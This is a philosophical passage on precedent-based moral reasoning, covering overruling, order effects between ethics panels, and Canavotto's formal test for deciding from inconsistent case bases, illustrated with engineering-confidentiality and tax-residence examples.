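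Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, had earlier defended analogy on quite different grounds. She argues that it has practical advantages, without claiming that it has any special rational force. In her view, judges will sometimes be wrong whether they reason freely or by analogy, but analogy gives them a wealth of data that many judges have built up over time. It also corrects biases that might lead a judge to give earlier decisions too little weight, and keeps legal change gradual.

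Her point about bias applies to ethics too. Engineer A had a paying client, so he had an obvious interest in concluding that the wiring was not his responsibility. It would have been useful for him to check his reasoning against verdicts about other engineers, made by people who gained nothing by them. The data and the collaboration are also valuable in ethics, provided the earlier judges did not just copy one another. Gradual change is a more doubtful advantage, because it helps only if the starting point is roughly right.

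### Entrenchment and overruling

In the early 1990s, the bioethicist John Arras worried that if people's agreement on casuistry's paradigm cases reflects a prejudice, or the interests of whoever chose the cases, careful comparison will spread the error to new cases and make it look well supported.

Engineering has an example of such a starting point. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that told engineers to treat the protection of a client's or employer's interests as their first professional obligation. Imagine a board applying that code to an engineer who had promised confidentiality when other people were in danger. In the notation of the reason model, his situation is {d1, k1}, where d1 is the danger and k1 the promise. The board might well have recorded

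({d1, k1}, {k1}, silence)

Under the reason model, this one verdict requires an engineer to stay silent whenever they have made such a promise and the danger is the only reason to disclose. A consistency check would not reveal the error, because a case base in which every case is decided for the client is consistent.

The law's remedy is to overrule earlier decisions. *Justice Souter's Common Law* (2018) opens with a remark by David Souter, then retired from the US Supreme Court, that there are "no resolutions immune to rethinking when the significance of old facts may have changed". In a speech at Harvard in 2010, Souter applied this idea to racial segregation. The Court allowed separate railway carriages for black passengers in 1896 and struck down separate schools in 1954. He suggested that the earlier judges remembered slavery, and that separate but equal carriages looked like progress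 by comparison. By 1954, the judges no longer made that comparison and could see that enforced separation marked black children as inferior. If Souter was right, the later Court recognised a reason that the earlier judges had failed to see, rather than just ranking the old reasons differently. A program with a fixed list of factors could not have recognised a new reason.

Overruling corrects only the precedents that somebody challenges. Baude (2023), in *Precedent and Discretion*, writes that the US Supreme Court had overruled or severely limited several precedents in each of the two previous years, and that every overruling draws criticism because the norm of following precedent is so widely repeated. He thinks scholars should worry less about the decisions the Court discards and give more attention to those it keeps. People who maintain a moral case base have the same reason to examine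 its unchallenged verdicts, perhaps by asking tenants as well as engineers to review them.

The lack of authority in ethics is an advantage here. A trial judge cannot overrule a supreme court, but anyone with a strong enough argument may reject a stored moral verdict if that verdict is only evidence. This answers Arras's objection only so far as people can base their criticism on something other than the suspect verdicts, such as a principle, a clear case of another kind, or the testimony of those the verdicts harm.

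Deleting the bad verdict may not be enough either. Suppose that, while the 1912-style precedent stood, another engineer faced {d1, k1, k2}, where k2 means that disclosure would gravely harm the client. The precedent forced silence, and the board again gave the promise as its reason:

({d1, k1, k2}, {k1}, silence)

If the board now deletes the first case, the second still ranks the promise above the danger and still forces silence in {d1, k1}. The case base has to record which decisions the board made freely and which an earlier case forced, so that people can reopen the forced ones when the earlier case is deleted.

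### When the order of decisions changes the verdict

A verdict may also be in a case base because it came first. Suppose an ethics board has two panels. The northern panel thinks danger to other people outweighs a promise of confidentiality, while the southern panel thinks the promise outweighs the danger, even if the client caused it. The northern panel is due to hear a case about a building weakened by a flood, {d1, k1}. The southern panel is due to hear one about a building that the client has wired badly, which adds the client's fault, d2, giving {d1, d2, k1}. Each panel must follow the other's earlier decisions.

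| Who decides first | Flooded building {d1, k1} | Badly wired building {d1, d2, k1} |
|---|---|---|
| Northern panel | Disclosure, because of the danger | Disclosure forced |
| Southern panel | Silence forced | Silence, because of the promise |

If the northern panel goes first, it ranks {d1} above {k1}. The second situation has the same danger and no new reason for silence, so the southern panel has to require disclosure. If the southern panel goes first, it ranks {k1} above d1 and d2 together, and so above {d1} alone. The northern panel must then accept silence about the flooded building, where the argument for disclosure is even weaker. Both verdicts are reversed, although the facts and the panels' opinions are the same in both rows.

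A single judge with a settled ranking of the reasons would reach the same verdicts in either order. The order matters when judges disagree, or when one judge is unsure and might decide either way.

Courts can defend this effect because the parties to a lawsuit need an answer now and other people will plan around it. Horty's argument from coordination also supports it, because if a group mainly needs a common ranking, it may not matter much which member's case came up first. But whether tenants learn that their building may collapse should not depend on which building an inspector reached first. A designer can avoid the effect by asking each panel for its verdict without showing it the other's. Independent verdicts are also better evidence, but the case base will then contain conflicts.

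### Using a case base that contains conflicts

Legal case bases contain conflicts too, and courts have ways to resolve them that do not require anyone to decide the merits again. Di Florio and colleagues formalise two. One is overruling. The other is to disregard a decision that a court made *per incuriam*, which means in ignorance of a precedent that bound it. Their running example has features p, q and r that favour the plaintiff and t and v that favour the defendant. Four of its decisions matter here, in order of date:

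| Court | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supreme Court | p | t, v | Plaintiff |
| 2. Supreme Court, with power to overrule itself | p, r | t, v | Defendant |
| 3. Court of Appeal | p | t, v | Plaintiff |
| 4. Court of Appeal | p, q | t | Defendant |

The High Court, which is below both of these courts, must now decide a dispute with p and q on one side and t and v on the other. Under the result model, decisions 1 and 3 favour the plaintiff and decision 4 favours the defendant. But in decision 2 the Supreme Court found for the defendant even though the plaintiff's position was stronger than in decision 1, so it overruled decision 1. The Court of Appeal ignored decision 2 when it made decision 3, so decision 3 does not bind. That leaves decision 4, so the defendant should win.

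The High Court can work all this out from the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts. The northern and southern panels are not ranked, and neither are two ethicists or two national boards of engineers. Dates don't help much either, because a newer moral verdict is not necessarily better than an older one.

Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a suggestion of Horty's that needs neither ranks nor dates. The reason model's demand for consistency breaks down if the case base is already inconsistent, because no new decision could meet it and the model would forbid them all. Canavotto asks only that a new decision should add no new inconsistency. Write Γ for the case base, c for the new decision, and inc(Γ) for the set of pairs of opposing reasons that Γ ranks in both orders. The decision is permissible exactly when

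inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

For a consistent case base, this is equivalent to the original requirement. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, no matter what conflicts the case base contains. Nobody therefore has a duty to decide both ways.

She also gives a practical test. It rules out a decision if at least one precedent defeats it and no precedent supports it.

- A precedent defeats the decision if it went the other way, its reason is present in the new situation, and the new decision's reason was present in the precedent.
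- A precedent supports the decision if it went the same way, its reason is part of the new decision's reason, and every opposing factor in the new situation was also present in the precedent.

Canavotto's test takes much less work than checking every pair of opposing reasons. Ten factors on each side produce about a million such pairs, whereas the test needs at most 90 comparisons when there are 30 precedents on each side.

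Suppose the northern panel has decided for disclosure about the flooded building, and the southern panel has independently decided for silence about the badly wired one. Their verdicts conflict because the northern panel ranks the danger above the promise and the southern panel does the reverse. The last row of the table uses another factor, d3, which means that the people in danger have asked the engineer whether they are safe.

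| New situation | Is disclosure permissible? | Is silence permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| {d1, k1} | Yes, the northern verdict supports it | Yes, the southern verdict supports it |
| {d1, k1, k2} | No, the southern verdict defeats it and nothing supports it | Yes |
| {d1, d2, d3, k1} | Yes | No, the northern verdict defeats it and nothing supports it |

In the second row, an engineer who wants to disclose cannot rely on the northern verdict, because the northern panel never had to consider grave harm to the client. In the third row, an engineer who wants to keep quiet cannot rely on the southern verdict, because in the southern case nobody in the badly wired building had asked about their safety. The conflicting verdicts apply to different ranges of new situations, so together they can still settle some of them.

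Support can also fail because the new case lacks the reason that won before. In one of Canavotto's examples, Mr A and Mrs B have each spent only one month abroad and want to change their country for tax purposes. Mr A has a permanent job, a bank account and a car in the new country but loses because his stay was so short. Mrs B has a job and a bank account there but still owns a house at home, and she wins because of the job. Mr C has also been away for a month and kept his house, and he has a bank account and a car abroad but no job. He must lose, because Mr A's case shows that a bank account and a car are not enough after so short a stay, and Mrs B won because of a job that Mr C does not have.

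### What Canavotto's account leaves open

If a new engineer faces the flooded building's situation again, {d1, k1}, the account allows her either to disclose or to keep quiet, so it doesn't settle the question on which the panels disagreed. When every decision would contradict some precedent, Canavotto suggests counting precedents. One decision is better than another if fewer precedents defeat it and at least as many support it. If three panels had decided {d1, k1} for disclosure and one for silence, disclosure would have three supporters and one defeater, while silence would have one supporter and three defeaters. In a simple dispute like this, her criterion amounts to a majority vote among past decisions.

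The quality of a vote depends on how the voters were chosen. A board that publishes fifty opinions a year will outvote one that publishes five, and ten verdicts count as ten even if nine of the judges copied the first. Canavotto does not offer the criterion as a way to find out who is right, and it does not measure how carefully anyone reasoned. She also leaves some formal questions unanswered. The criterion compares individual decisions, so it may not produce a better outcome overall if some decisions for disclosure are better than some decisions for silence but worse than others. It also does not determine which reason to record when several would justify the better outcome, although that choice affects later cases. Finally, she thinks it is worth asking whether a decision that contradicts no precedent is always better than one that contradicts some.

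The second row of the panels' table is more troubling if moral verdicts are only evidence. The northern verdict left {d1, k1, k2} open, but the southern verdict now requires silence there, although the northern panel has contradicted it on the basic conflict between danger and a promise. This is reasonable for a court, because a precedent keeps its force until someone overrules it. But for an engineer looking for the right answer, the northern panel's disagreement is a reason to trust the southern verdict less everywhere, even in situations that the northern panel never considered. She should therefore treat {d1, k1, k2} as an open question and look at both panels' reasons.
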